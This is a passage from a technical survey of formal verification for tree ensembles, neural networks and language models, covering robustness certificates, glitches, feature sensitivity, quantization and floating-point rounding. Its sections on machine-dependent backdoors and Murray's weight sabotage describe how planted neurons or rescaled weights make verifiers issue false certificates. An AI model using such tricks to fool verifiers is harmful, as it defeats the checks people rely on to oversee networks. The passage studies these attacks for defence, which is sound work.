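An ordinary tree ensemble is hard to verify because two changes to the input may each flip one tree's output but be impossible to make together. Calzavara and colleagues avoid this problem by training only ensembles that are easy to verify. In their ensembles, each tree returns a label and the majority decides.

In their example, three trees split the same feature at 10, 12 and 17. An input has the value 11, and an attacker can change it by up to 2. Lowering the value below 10 flips one tree and raising it above 12 flips another, but no change does both. At most one tree is wrong at a time, so the majority label is robust, although two of the trees are not robust on their own. A verifier that checked each tree separately and counted the failures would wrongly report an attack.

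This cannot happen if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always more than 2k apart, where k is the largest change allowed. An attacker can move a feature by at most k in either direction, a range of 2k, so the feature can cross thresholds in at most one tree. Attacks on different trees must therefore change different features, and an attacker can combine them. Calzavara and colleagues call such a model a large-spread ensemble.

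When distance is the largest change in any one feature, the verifier only has to check each tree separately and count how many give, or can be made to give, the wrong label. The ensemble is robust if fewer than half do. For other distances, the verifier also has to find the set of attacks with the smallest total size that makes a majority of trees wrong. Either way, the running time is close to proportional to the total number of nodes.

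The restriction limits what a model can learn. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and k is 0.01, at most 50 trees can use it. The two lending trees have thresholds 0.1 apart, so they meet the condition only for changes smaller than 0.05. Calzavara and colleagues train an ordinary ensemble and then prune it until it meets the condition. On four public data sets, verification took seconds, and the pruned ensembles were more robust than ordinary ones but less accurate on unmodified inputs. The team considers the loss of accuracy acceptable.

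### Certifying that a helpful change exists

A rejected applicant wants a change that flips the decision, which is the opposite of robustness. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) trains gradient-boosted models to provide such changes within a limit on the applicant's effort, and certifies them. An earlier method, RABIT, added up the lowest leaf value that the applicant could reach in each tree. That sum can never exceed the applicant's current score, because making no change is always within the limit. RABIT therefore cannot certify a helpful change for any rejected applicant.

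Hossain and colleagues go through the trees in order, choose a favourable branch in each one, and shrink the box of permitted inputs to match. Suppose an applicant in the lending example has an income of 5.05 and can change it by up to 0.06. The worst leaves they can reach are −1 in tree A and −0.5 in tree B, a total of −1.5. Choosing tree A's leaf below 5 gives +1 instead of −1 and restricts the box to incomes below 5, where the only leaf they can reach in tree B is −0.5. The total is then 0.5, so an income of 4.999 is certain to bring approval.

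This certificate is sound but incomplete, because an early commitment may exclude the only change that works. In the team's experiments, a direct search found far more helpful changes than the certificate did. The certificate is mainly useful during training, when it shows after every tree how many rejected applicants have a guaranteed way to get approved.

### Glitches

Oddly, the applicant at 5.05 can gain approval by earning less. Many lenders want a cutoff, and any cutoff makes a model non-robust for applicants close to it. But few would want to reject someone who earns slightly more than one approved applicant and slightly less than another. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern a glitch.

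A glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ in only one feature, with x between the other two. The output at x must be either below both of the other outputs or above both. The magnitude of the glitch is

min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻|.

For incomes of 4.99, 5.05 and 5.1, the lending model's scores are 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5. The score falls by 2 and then rises by 2, and the incomes span 0.11, so the magnitude is 2/0.11, or about 18. It approaches 20 as the lowest income moves closer to 5.

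If a function has a Lipschitz bound L, no glitch can have a magnitude above L/2, because x is always within half the span of one of its neighbours. However, a function with no Lipschitz bound may also have no glitches. The step at 0.37 is an example, since its output never falls as its input rises.

In a tree ensemble, a glitch requires at least two thresholds on the same feature. Chandra and colleagues state that the thresholds must belong to different trees, but their proof requires only that there be two. A single tree can produce a glitch if it splits a feature at 5 and again at 5.1, and returns 1, −1 and 1 in the three intervals.

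To see whether ordinary robustness checks could find such anomalies, Chandra and colleagues used Chen's verification tool to check a 60-tree model for a public benchmark called ijcnn1 on inputs near each of 2,200 test points. The tool found 258 violations of robustness. They classed 35 as anticipated, because training examples near the test point had different labels, 137 as unanticipated, because the nearby examples all had the same label, and 86 as inconclusive, because there were too few nearby examples to compare.

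They conclude that robustness checks would raise a substantial number of false alarms. The ijcnn1 result is weak support for this, as only 14% of the violations were anticipated. The proportion varies widely between models, from 389 of 392 violations on a diabetes model to none of 461 on a web spam model. Glitches near the test points were much rarer on the ijcnn1 and diabetes models, at 34 and 23. A glitch doesn't prove an error either, because at least one in the ijcnn1 model matched an oscillation in the training labels.

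One model predicts whether a breast lump is malignant. One of its features measures how many indentations the cell outlines have, and more indentations usually indicate a higher risk. As this feature rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, with all others fixed, the predicted risk falls from 0.80 to 0.29 and then rises to 0.71. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

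However, the published example gives the standard error of the cell radius as −0.6, and a standard error cannot be negative. The solver could return this value because its search was not limited to possible inputs. A real patient might still trigger the glitch, because a tree treats all values below its lowest threshold alike, but the example does not establish this.

Detecting glitches is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. The proof reduces from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of yes-or-no variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause involves three variables. For each clause, a tree of depth 3 returns 1 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 0 otherwise. The ensemble contains two copies of each tree, each placed under a split on an extra feature. One copy is active when this feature is low, the other when it is high, and neither in between.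 As the feature rises, the score therefore drops from the number of satisfied clauses to zero and then recovers. The drop is large enough to count as a glitch only if some assignment satisfies every clause.

The team's tool, Vikriti, extends Kantchelian's program from one unknown input to three. It found glitches in all 15 models tested, which had between 4 and 1,000 trees. Within a limit of 5,000 seconds, it proved that it had found the largest glitch in 10 of the models. For the other five, it returned the largest glitch it had found when time ran out. One of these five was the breast-cancer model, which has only 60 trees of depth 3, so the number of trees alone does not predict how hard the search is.

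Searching for a glitch in one chosen feature is easier. Vikriti finished nearly all of these searches using the mixed-integer solver Gurobi, taking under 40 minutes on average even for the slowest model. With Z3, the theorem prover that Chaudhuri and colleagues used to prove continuity, every search on ten of the models timed out.

### Sensitivity to chosen features

A tester may also want to know whether a particular feature, such as sex or race, can change a decision. Chen's method works for any box of inputs, so a tester can settle this for one applicant by fixing all the applicant's other features and letting that one take every possible value.

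In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) check for sensitivity across all possible applicants at once. A model is sensitive to a set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features get different labels, each with high confidence. Their slides, *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, give the example of two 25-year-old men whose spending is 50,000 and 55,000. The model is confident about both but approves a loan for only one. A lender may want the model to be sensitive to spending, but sensitivity to a feature that should not affect the decision is evidence of unfairness.

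The search is harder than a check around one known input because the features outside the chosen set can also take any values. Varshney and colleagues (2026) proved that the search is NP-hard even if every tree has only one split. The other features must bring the total score close enough to the decision boundary for a change in the chosen features to change the decision. Finding such values resembles deciding whether some selection of numbers adds up to a given total, which is NP-complete.

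Ahmad and colleagues encoded the problem as linear constraints on 0-1 variables, and their tool could find sensitive pairs in reasonably large ensembles. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues used an optimised mixed-integer program that handles up to 800 trees of depth 8 and more than two labels. They also require the pairs to stay close to the training data. Earlier methods often returned pairs far from that data, which are hard to interpret, such as the breast-cancer example with a negative standard error.

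### Counting sensitive regions

A single sensitive pair shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts sensitive regions. The thresholds on all the features divide the input space into regions of constant output. A region is sensitive if changing the chosen features can move an input from it to another region by crossing at most d thresholds, and the two regions' outputs differ by more than G.

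In one example, two trees use two features with two thresholds each, which gives nine regions. With d = 1 and G = 80, only two regions are sensitive to the first feature. These two regions are counterparts of each other and have scores of −15 and 70.

This count can differ greatly from the share of people affected. The lending model has three regions, and with d = 1 and G = 1 all three are sensitive, because crossing one threshold changes the score by 2. An applicant with an income of 50 counts as sensitive, even though that income would have to fall by almost 45 to change the decision. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. A tester applying this rule would also need to know how wide the regions are and how many applicants fall in each.

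A program can compute an exact count with an algebraic decision diagram, a compressed tree in which identical branches share nodes. It builds one diagram for the whole ensemble, subtracts a copy in which the chosen features have changed, and counts the cases where the difference exceeds G. However, the diagram soon becomes too large for memory.

The team's tool, XCount, instead splits the problem into subproblems, each of which fixes the values of the chosen features before and after the change. This removes many branches from the trees. XCount then finds which settings of the other features produce a large enough difference. It cannot simply add the results, because the same region may appear in several subproblems.

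XCount avoids double counting by keeping a random sample of sensitive regions. Before adding regions from a new subproblem, it removes from the sample any region that the new subproblem also contains. If the sample grows too large, it halves the sampling probability and discards each stored region with probability 1/2. At the end, it estimates the number of sensitive regions by dividing the sample size by the final sampling probability. For example, if the sample holds 5,000 regions and the probability is 1/1,024, the estimate is 5.12 million.

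The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives a maximum sample size of about 6,600 regions, unless the number of subproblems is astronomically large. The failure probability comes from the randomness of the count, and the guarantee holds for any tree ensemble, however abruptly its output jumps.

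Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 benchmark instances from ten data sets, with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. Given 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per instance, XCount solved 1,552, compared with 721 for the exact counter Ganak, 579 for the approximate counter ApproxMC, and 153 for the single large diagram. Where an exact count was available, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it. XCount solved fewer than half of the instances with more than 400 thresholds, so it still cannot handle many practical models.

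They also used the counts to compare ways of training. When they increased a penalty that discourages unnecessary splits in models for census data, accuracy barely changed, but the number of sensitive regions tended to fall. Models with nearly the same test accuracy can therefore differ considerably in how often a change in one feature alters their output.

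## Neural networks: kinks, thresholds and computer arithmetic

A neural network made of weighted sums and ReLUs has no jumps, but like a tree ensemble it has too many pieces to list. Each ReLU is either on, when it returns its input, or off, when it returns zero. Within a piece, these states are fixed and the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Because 100 ReLUs allow up to 2^100 combinations of states, a verifier computes bounds on the output that hold across many pieces. As with trees, the specification usually requires the label to stay the same for every input in a perturbation set, and checking it is verification in the software engineer's sense.

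Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, as Chaudhuri and colleagues did for ordinary programs, so a property proved for a network can fail in the program people run, which computes with rounding.

### Intervals, linear bounds and splitting

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. For inputs from −1 to 1, its output runs from 0 to 1. The simplest verifier passes intervals through the network. Each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, so the verifier gives the sum a range of 0 to 2. The upper limit is too high because the two ReLUs can never both return 1. The intervals don't record that both ReLUs depend on the same x, just as adding each tree's maximum ignores that one input must reach all of those leaves.

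Linear relaxation keeps track of x. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is never above the line that joins its two end values:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For inputs from −1 to 1, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add these upper bounds, x cancels and leaves 1. ReLU(z) is also at least az for any slope a between 0 and 1. Using a slope of 0 for both ReLUs gives a lower bound of 0, so the linear bounds are exact here.

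They are not always exact. Suppose a third neuron changes the output to

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5),

and the specification requires the output to stay above −0.1. The true minimum is 0, which the network reaches at x = 0 and x = 1. Intervals give a lower limit of −1. The upper line for the third ReLU is (x + 1)/4, so with slopes a and b for the first two, the output is at least (a − b)x − (x + 1)/2. Setting a = b gives −1 again. The best choice is a − b = 0.5, which gives −0.5, still too low to prove the specification.

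Branch-and-bound splits the problem and bounds each part separately. For x between 0 and 1, the first ReLU returns x, the second returns 0, and the upper line for the third is x/2, so the output is at least x − x = 0. For x between −1 and 0, the third ReLU returns 0 and the output is −x, which is also at least 0, so one split is enough to prove the specification. The same split tightens the interval bounds for the absolute value, because on each side one ReLU returns 0 and the other returns between 0 and 1.

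A verifier can divide the problem into parts by splitting the range of an input or the state of a neuron. It stops working on a part when the bound proves the specification there or when it finds a counterexample. In exact arithmetic, splitting on every undecided ReLU eventually gives a definite answer, so the method can be complete. But splitting every part in two 30 times creates about a billion parts.

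Probably no verifier can avoid this difficulty on every network, because verifying ReLU networks is as hard as 3-SAT, the problem used above to show that glitches are hard to find. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) turns logical formulas into test networks. Each yes-or-no variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, and the network computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The clause "p or not q" becomes ReLU(q − p), which is 1 when p is 0 and q is 1, the only combination that makes the clause false, and 0 for the other three combinations. The network's output is 1 minus the sum of these clause neurons. When every input is 0 or 1, the output can reach 1 only if some assignment satisfies every clause, so a verifier that could always quickly decide whether this happens would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

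### From a bound on scores to a certificate for a label

A verifier certifies a label by bounding the continuous scores that determine it. It adds a final layer that subtracts each other label's score from the current label's score. If every difference stays above zero across the perturbation set, the label cannot change.

The verifier has to subtract the scores before bounding them. Suppose label A scores |x| + 0.5 and label B scores |x|, with x between −1 and 1. Bounding each score separately gives 0.5 to 1.5 for A and 0 to 1 for B. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that A always scores higher. Subtracting the scores in the added layer cancels the weights on the shared ReLUs, leaving a difference of 0.5 for every x.

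### Neurons that jump

In a binarized network, every weight is +1 or −1 and every neuron is on or off, so there are jumps inside the network as well as at its output. For example, suppose a neuron has three inputs of weight +1, each equal to +1 when on and −1 when off. The weighted sum is 3, 1, −1 or −3 when three, two, one or none of the inputs are on, respectively. If the neuron fires when the sum is positive, it fires exactly when at least two inputs are on. An input with weight −1 counts toward this threshold when it is off. Each neuron is therefore a counting constraint of the form "at least k of these n conditions hold".

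A SAT solver, which looks for values that satisfy a logical formula, can handle a threshold constraint such as "at least two of three inputs are on". For inputs a, b and c, the formula is (a or b) and (a or c) and (b or c). This encoding is impractical for larger neurons, because "at least 51 of 100" would need a clause for every set of 50 inputs, or about 10^29 clauses. The encoding can instead use helper variables, each of which is true when at least j of the first i inputs are on. That happens if at least j of the first i − 1 inputs are on, or if input i is on and at least j − 1 of the earlier ones are. About 5,000 helper variables are then enough for the 100-input neuron.

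Integer programming is even more compact. If y is 1 when the three-input neuron fires and 0 otherwise, the constraints

2y ≤ a + b + c ≤ 1 + 2y

describe it completely, with a, b and c equal to 0 or 1. A decision diagram reads the inputs one at a time and merges cases with the same count so far. After two inputs, the neuron is certain to fire if both are on, certain not to fire if both are off, and otherwise depends on the last input. The diagram also shows that 4 of the 8 input combinations make the neuron fire. For a whole network, such a diagram can count the inputs that change the label instead of finding just one, but it can run out of memory, as the diagrams for tree ensembles did.

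Jumps also change which splits are useful. When a ReLU's input lies between −δ and δ, its upper line is at most δ/2 above the true value, so the error vanishes as the verifier splits the input range more finely. For a threshold neuron, the output bounds stay at 0 and 1 however small δ is, as long as the interval contains inputs on both sides of the threshold. Splitting on whether the neuron is on or off avoids this, because its output is then constant in each part.

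### Quantized networks

A quantized network stores its weights, and often its intermediate results, as low-precision numbers such as 8-bit integers, to save memory and time. It computes a different function from the original network, so a proof about the original does not necessarily apply to it.

Suppose a classifier chooses label A when 0.34a + 0.34b − 0.66c is positive and label B otherwise. At a = b = c = 1 the score is 0.02, and changing each input by up to 0.01 cannot make it negative, so the classifier has a valid certificate for label A at that point. Quantizing the weights by rounding them to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.3a + 0.3b − 0.7c, which is −0.1 at the same point, so the quantized classifier returns label B.

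A proof for the original network carries over to the rounded one if its margin is large enough. In this example, rounding changes each weight by at most 0.05, so for inputs between 0 and 1 it changes the score by at most 0.15. If the original score stays above 0.15 throughout the perturbation set, the score with rounded weights stays positive. In a deeper network, each layer passes on the errors of the layers before it and may add its own, so the required margin can become much larger. The alternative is to verify the quantized network directly, using integer constraints.

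Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying quantized networks exactly is PSPACE-hard when the specification can also refer to individual bits. Researchers believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The proof allows a short specification to declare very wide numbers. But if the width is fixed, for example at 8 bits, a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, so deciding whether one exists is in NP.

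### The 2025 verification competition

Since 2020, developers of verifiers have compared their tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In 2025, eight teams submitted tools and one later withdrew (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The tools ran on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Each benchmark was a set of related networks and specifications with a total time limit of six hours.

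The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound. It repeatedly adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent, which tightens the bound much as the value 0.5 did in the example above. NeuralSAT, in second place, learns from conflicting choices, a technique from SAT solvers. PyRAT, in third, encloses the possible values at each layer in zonotopes, which are symmetric many-sided shapes that keep some of the relationships between neurons.

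The networks ranged from about 100 parameters, in the SAT ReLU benchmark, which is meant to test the verifiers themselves, to 138 million, in the image classifier VGGNet16. The collision-avoidance networks in another benchmark have 13,000. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, because the specification matters too. Some VGGNet16 specifications let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. The extended track included two small vision transformers, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each, and traffic-sign classifiers with up to 1.7 million parameters. The traffic-sign classifiers have neurons that return only the sign of their input, so they test verifiers on the jumps described above.

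A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and an unsolved case earned nothing. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100 however many cases it solved, so the ranking does not show how close the tools are to solving every case. The teams also voted on which benchmarks belonged in the regular track, and the vote may have favoured problems their tools could already handle.

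When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed violation only if the counterexample worked when they ran the network in onnxruntime, a standard program. But as Manino and colleagues point out, the tools are supposed to reason about real numbers. So a tool could prove a property correctly and still lose points to a counterexample that exists only because of rounding. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next edition for July 24–25, 2026, in Lisbon, with procedures similar to those of recent years.

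An international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), gives a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove that neural networks are robust. The properties it covers include stability, meaning that the output stays the same or nearly the same across a stated set of inputs. It also covers how to use the methods from design to operation. It does not set a level of robustness that every network must reach, so a developer still has to choose and justify the perturbation set.

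### Why the order of addition matters

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again. As a result,

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

In exact arithmetic both equal 1. In 64-bit arithmetic both also equal 1, but the same thing happens at 2^53.

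A neuron adds up many products, and because computers round the sums, the order of addition can slightly change the result. That order depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together), and on parallel hardware it can vary between runs. A verified network can therefore compute several different functions in practice, and the small differences can change which word a language model produces.

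Rounding can break even simple properties of a function. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of a ReLU, always increases with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, Manino and colleagues found that an input of 15 gives 0.9375 but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. The drop is less than a ten-millionth, but a proof that SoftSign never decreases would not hold for the program.

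Many verifiers account for rounding errors in their own calculations by rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up, which guarantees that the interval contains the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that this interval need not contain the result on the machine that runs the network. It does contain the machine's result if the verifier uses the same order of additions, precision and rounding rule as that machine, but it may not if the order differs.

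One of their examples adds 512 ones, then adds 2^24 and subtracts it. From left to right, every step is exact and the answer is 512, so a careful interval calculation also gives exactly 512. If a machine starts with 2^24 instead, each 1 it adds is lost to rounding, and it returns 0. Interval bounds could include this 0 if the verifier could find the order that gives the smallest answer. But sorting the numbers by size does not always find that order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general.

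### Backdoors that depend on the machine

To test whether this matters for real verifiers, Szász and colleagues hid backdoors in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The original network has two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons. They added a detector neuron that computes one of these order-sensitive sums from fixed numbers. If the result is unexpected, the backdoor activates and changes the network's predictions. Test accuracy is 98.11% with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active.

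They ran each network in eight set-ups, combining two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of 1 or 10 images. They then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on 100 test images. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the images. In the table, B is the number at which adding 1 stops having an effect.

| Detector's sum | Left to right | Possible in another order | Set-ups that activated the backdoor | Verifiers fooled |
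|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 groups, each adding B in four parts, then 1, then subtracting B in four parts | 0 | 1 to 15 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| 512 copies of 2/512, then B − B | 2 | 0 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| 512 ones, then B − B | 512 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Every verifier found the backdoor in the top row because calculating from left to right loses the ones to rounding, which widens the interval enough to cover the other results. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the middle row to luck, such as a tool happening to use wider intervals. The bottom row is weaker practical evidence than it seems, since none of the eight set-ups activated that backdoor. Szász and colleagues argue that it still counts as a failure because nobody can list every order of calculation a complex system might use.

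A backdoor that detects precision is more worrying. It computes B + 1 − B, which for B = 2^24 is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. It worked as designed in both formats and caused all ten verifiers to give wrong results. The backdoor requires only that the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions, which is easy to arrange but also easy to check for.

All these attacks need someone to plant the backdoor, so they are not evidence of how often rounding invalidates a certificate for an honestly trained network. Because such attacks are possible, though, anyone who verifies a network supplied by someone else has to know how the final system will run it. Szász and colleagues expect practical verifiers to need strong assumptions about that system, such as a fixed order of operations. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution, because its rounding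 error has a known limit.

### Verifying the network's code

Another approach is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small C programs that implement parts of neural networks or whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters. Each program contains a property to check, and for most programs the team knew whether the property holds. They ran functions with one input on every 32-bit value. For many larger programs, they built the network so that the property was either guaranteed to hold or guaranteed to fail.

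They then ran eight general-purpose software verifiers, which model 32-bit arithmetic exactly, for up to 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the cases correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no definite answer on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also reported 121 bugs that did not exist. ESBMC answered 162 cases correctly and none incorrectly. PeSCo gave 49 correct answers but classified 10 faulty programs as safe, which is the most dangerous kind of mistake. All the researchers help develop ESBMC, but they ran its published competition version unchanged.

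The tools solved an average of 42% of the cases on single layers, but below 10% on every group of complete networks. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 cases for one type of network, and 10 of those were for the smallest networks, with layers four neurons wide. On wider networks of this type, it solved only cases where the property failed, because finding one counterexample is easier than proving that none exist.

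Some wrong answers arose because the verifiers usually do not have the code for mathematical functions such as the exponential. Supplying that code removed almost all of the false alarms from CBMC and another tool, Pinaka, in the affected programs. With the same code, however, two other tools gave mostly wrong answers. Newer versions are also not always better overall. The 2026 version of ESBMC gave no wrong answers, down from 10 in the 2025 version, but it solved only 114 cases, down from 231.

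They also found some evidence that rounding rarely matters for large violations. They translated networks from VNN-COMP into C and reran the counterexamples that other tools had found. In 206 of 208 cases, at least one counterexample still worked. This is little evidence about proofs, however, because a proof must hold for the worst input, not just for the inputs that a search has found.

### Adding rounding error to a Lipschitz certificate

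A less demanding method keeps the proof about real numbers and adds a bound on how much rounding can change the result. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) does this for certificates that use a Lipschitz bound. The ordinary check requires m > L·ε for every rival, where m is the top score minus the rival's score, L is a Lipschitz bound on that difference, and ε is the certified distance.

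Rounding can make this check fail, even though L usually overstates how fast the scores change and so leaves some slack. Murray tested three image classifiers with a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. For each model, he found 30 pairs of inputs where the certifier guaranteed the same label for both but the 32-bit network gave them different labels. The distances were only about 4 × 10^(−8) to 2 × 10^(−6). At the distances normally used for these models, 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

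An attacker who controls the weights can change that. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel and leave L as it was. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the network loses much of the detail in its scores. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network labelled differently. The same attack refuted 204 certificates on a clothing classifier and 370 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

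No larger value of L would solve the problem, because rounding adds jumps to the output. Murray therefore allows for a fixed error as well as a proportional one, as Gazeau and colleagues did for ordinary programs. The new check is

m − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where m is now the margin that the 32-bit network actually returns. E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin at the tested input, and E₂ limits it at every other input within ε. Both are necessary because the proof starts from a rounded margin, moves to the exact network to use L, and then returns to the rounded network at the other input. With m = 0.8, L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the slack before rounding is 0.2. The certificate survives if each error is at most 0.05 but fails if each limit is 0.12.

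The certifier finds these limits layer by layer. If D is the limit on the error so far, the limit after the next layer is αD + β, where α is roughly the largest factor by which the layer can multiply a change in its input, and β covers the new rounding errors, which grow with the size of the numbers. The certifier also checks that no number can exceed the largest value the format can hold.

This limit holds whatever order the machine uses to add the products, so there is no need to search for the worst order, a search that Szász and colleagues consider difficult. Their example with 512 ones has an exact sum of 512, but the absolute values of all its terms add up to about 33.6 million. The standard error formula therefore allows the result to differ from 512 by about 1,028, which covers the possible answer of 0. However, the limit can be far wider than the errors that actually occur.

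Murray tightens it by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring some of the differences. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that each network classified correctly and the check certified.

| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit rounding included | Tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
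| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. Network size doesn't explain the exception, because the network for 62 classes of characters has the same architecture and loses less than one percentage point. The CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as large as the change the network has to withstand, compared with 35 times for the characters. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while the margin required by the ordinary check depends only on the size of the change.

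The new check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. On the three sabotaged networks it certified nothing at the usual distances, which is sound but gives the user no guarantee for any image. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. GPUPoly, an existing verifier that also allows for rounding, took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a GPU. GPUPoly lost most of its certificates on three of five image models, even in a version that Murray altered to undercount the rounding. The two tools certify different sets of changes. GPUPoly's sets are contained in Murray's, so its certificates guarantee less.

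A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but the certifier is ordinary Python code that nobody has formally verified. The theory assumes standard rounding and covers only networks whose activation functions do not round, such as ReLUs. It does not cover shortcuts that compute a convolution from different products, such as the fast Fourier transform. With 16-bit numbers, the check certifies nothing on any of the models. Manino and colleagues note that specialised chips may favour 16-bit or even 8-bit formats. Many of these chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, and Murray proposes modelling that combination next.

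## Language models: discrete text in, discrete tokens out

A language model is a neural network, but its input and output are text, which can't change gradually. To verify a language model in the software engineer's sense, a tester has to specify which changes to a prompt should leave the answer the same. The tester also has to check whether repeating the same prompt gives the same answer, because often it doesn't.

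### From text to tokens and back

A program called a tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A one-letter misspelling can make the tokeniser cut a word into three tokens instead of one. The network then computes a score for every token on the list. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, each proportional to e raised to the token's score.

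The output changes abruptly at the step where the program chooses a token. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest score, and random sampling draws one according to the probabilities. The program then adds the token to the text and runs the network again to choose the next. A near-tie in an image classifier can change one label, but if the tenth token from a language model changes, so does the input to every later step.

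### Perturbation sets for text

Someone testing an image classifier can let every pixel change by up to 1%. Text has no such natural small step, so someone testing a language model has to choose what kind of change to allow.

Character edits imitate typing mistakes and are easy to count. A text of 50 letters has 1,250 variants with one letter replaced and 765,625 with two. Synonym substitutions multiply faster: if a sentence has ten words with five synonyms each, there are six choices per word and 6^10, or about 60 million, possible sentences. At a thousand tests a second, a tester could run them all in 17 hours, but a sentence with twenty such words would take about 116,000 years. Formatting changes, such as a dash instead of a colon, often come from a short list, in which case the tester can run every combination. A tester can't list every paraphrase and can only collect examples.

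The set of input changes to verify against should contain only those that leave the correct answer the same. Limiting the number of edits or taking replacements from a synonym list doesn't guarantee this. For example, "firm" can replace "hard" in a description of a mattress but not of an exam.

The tester also has to decide what should stay the same in the output. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) compares four versions of each question: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and open-ended. The correct response looks different in each version, so the tester has to compare the meaning of the answers rather than their text. Comparing accuracy across formats can also mislead, because a random guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question but only a quarter of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options.

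### Interval bounds over word substitutions

A verifier can sometimes check all 60 million sentences without running the model on each one. Suppose a model adds up one score per word and labels a film review positive if the total is above zero. If every permitted word in each of the ten positions scores at least 0.1, the total is at least 1 for every sentence, so the model labels them all positive. The verifier only has to check 60 scores, one for each permitted word in each position.

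In a real network, later layers mix the words together, so the verifier needs bounds that it can pass through the layers. Jia et al. and Huang et al. separately introduced such bounds for text in 2019. For each position in the sentence, the verifier finds the minimum and maximum of each coordinate across the permitted words' vectors, which gives a box containing all of those vectors. It then passes the boxes through the network with interval arithmetic, as for images, to certify the label against every combination of substitutions.

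The boxes also contain points that correspond to no word. Suppose one word has the vector (1, 0) and its only synonym has (0, 1). Each word's two numbers sum to 1, but the box allows any sum from 0 to 2. A verifier can avoid this loss of precision by computing the first layer's weighted sums for each word separately, but later layers cause similar losses. Both teams therefore trained their networks to keep the intervals narrow.

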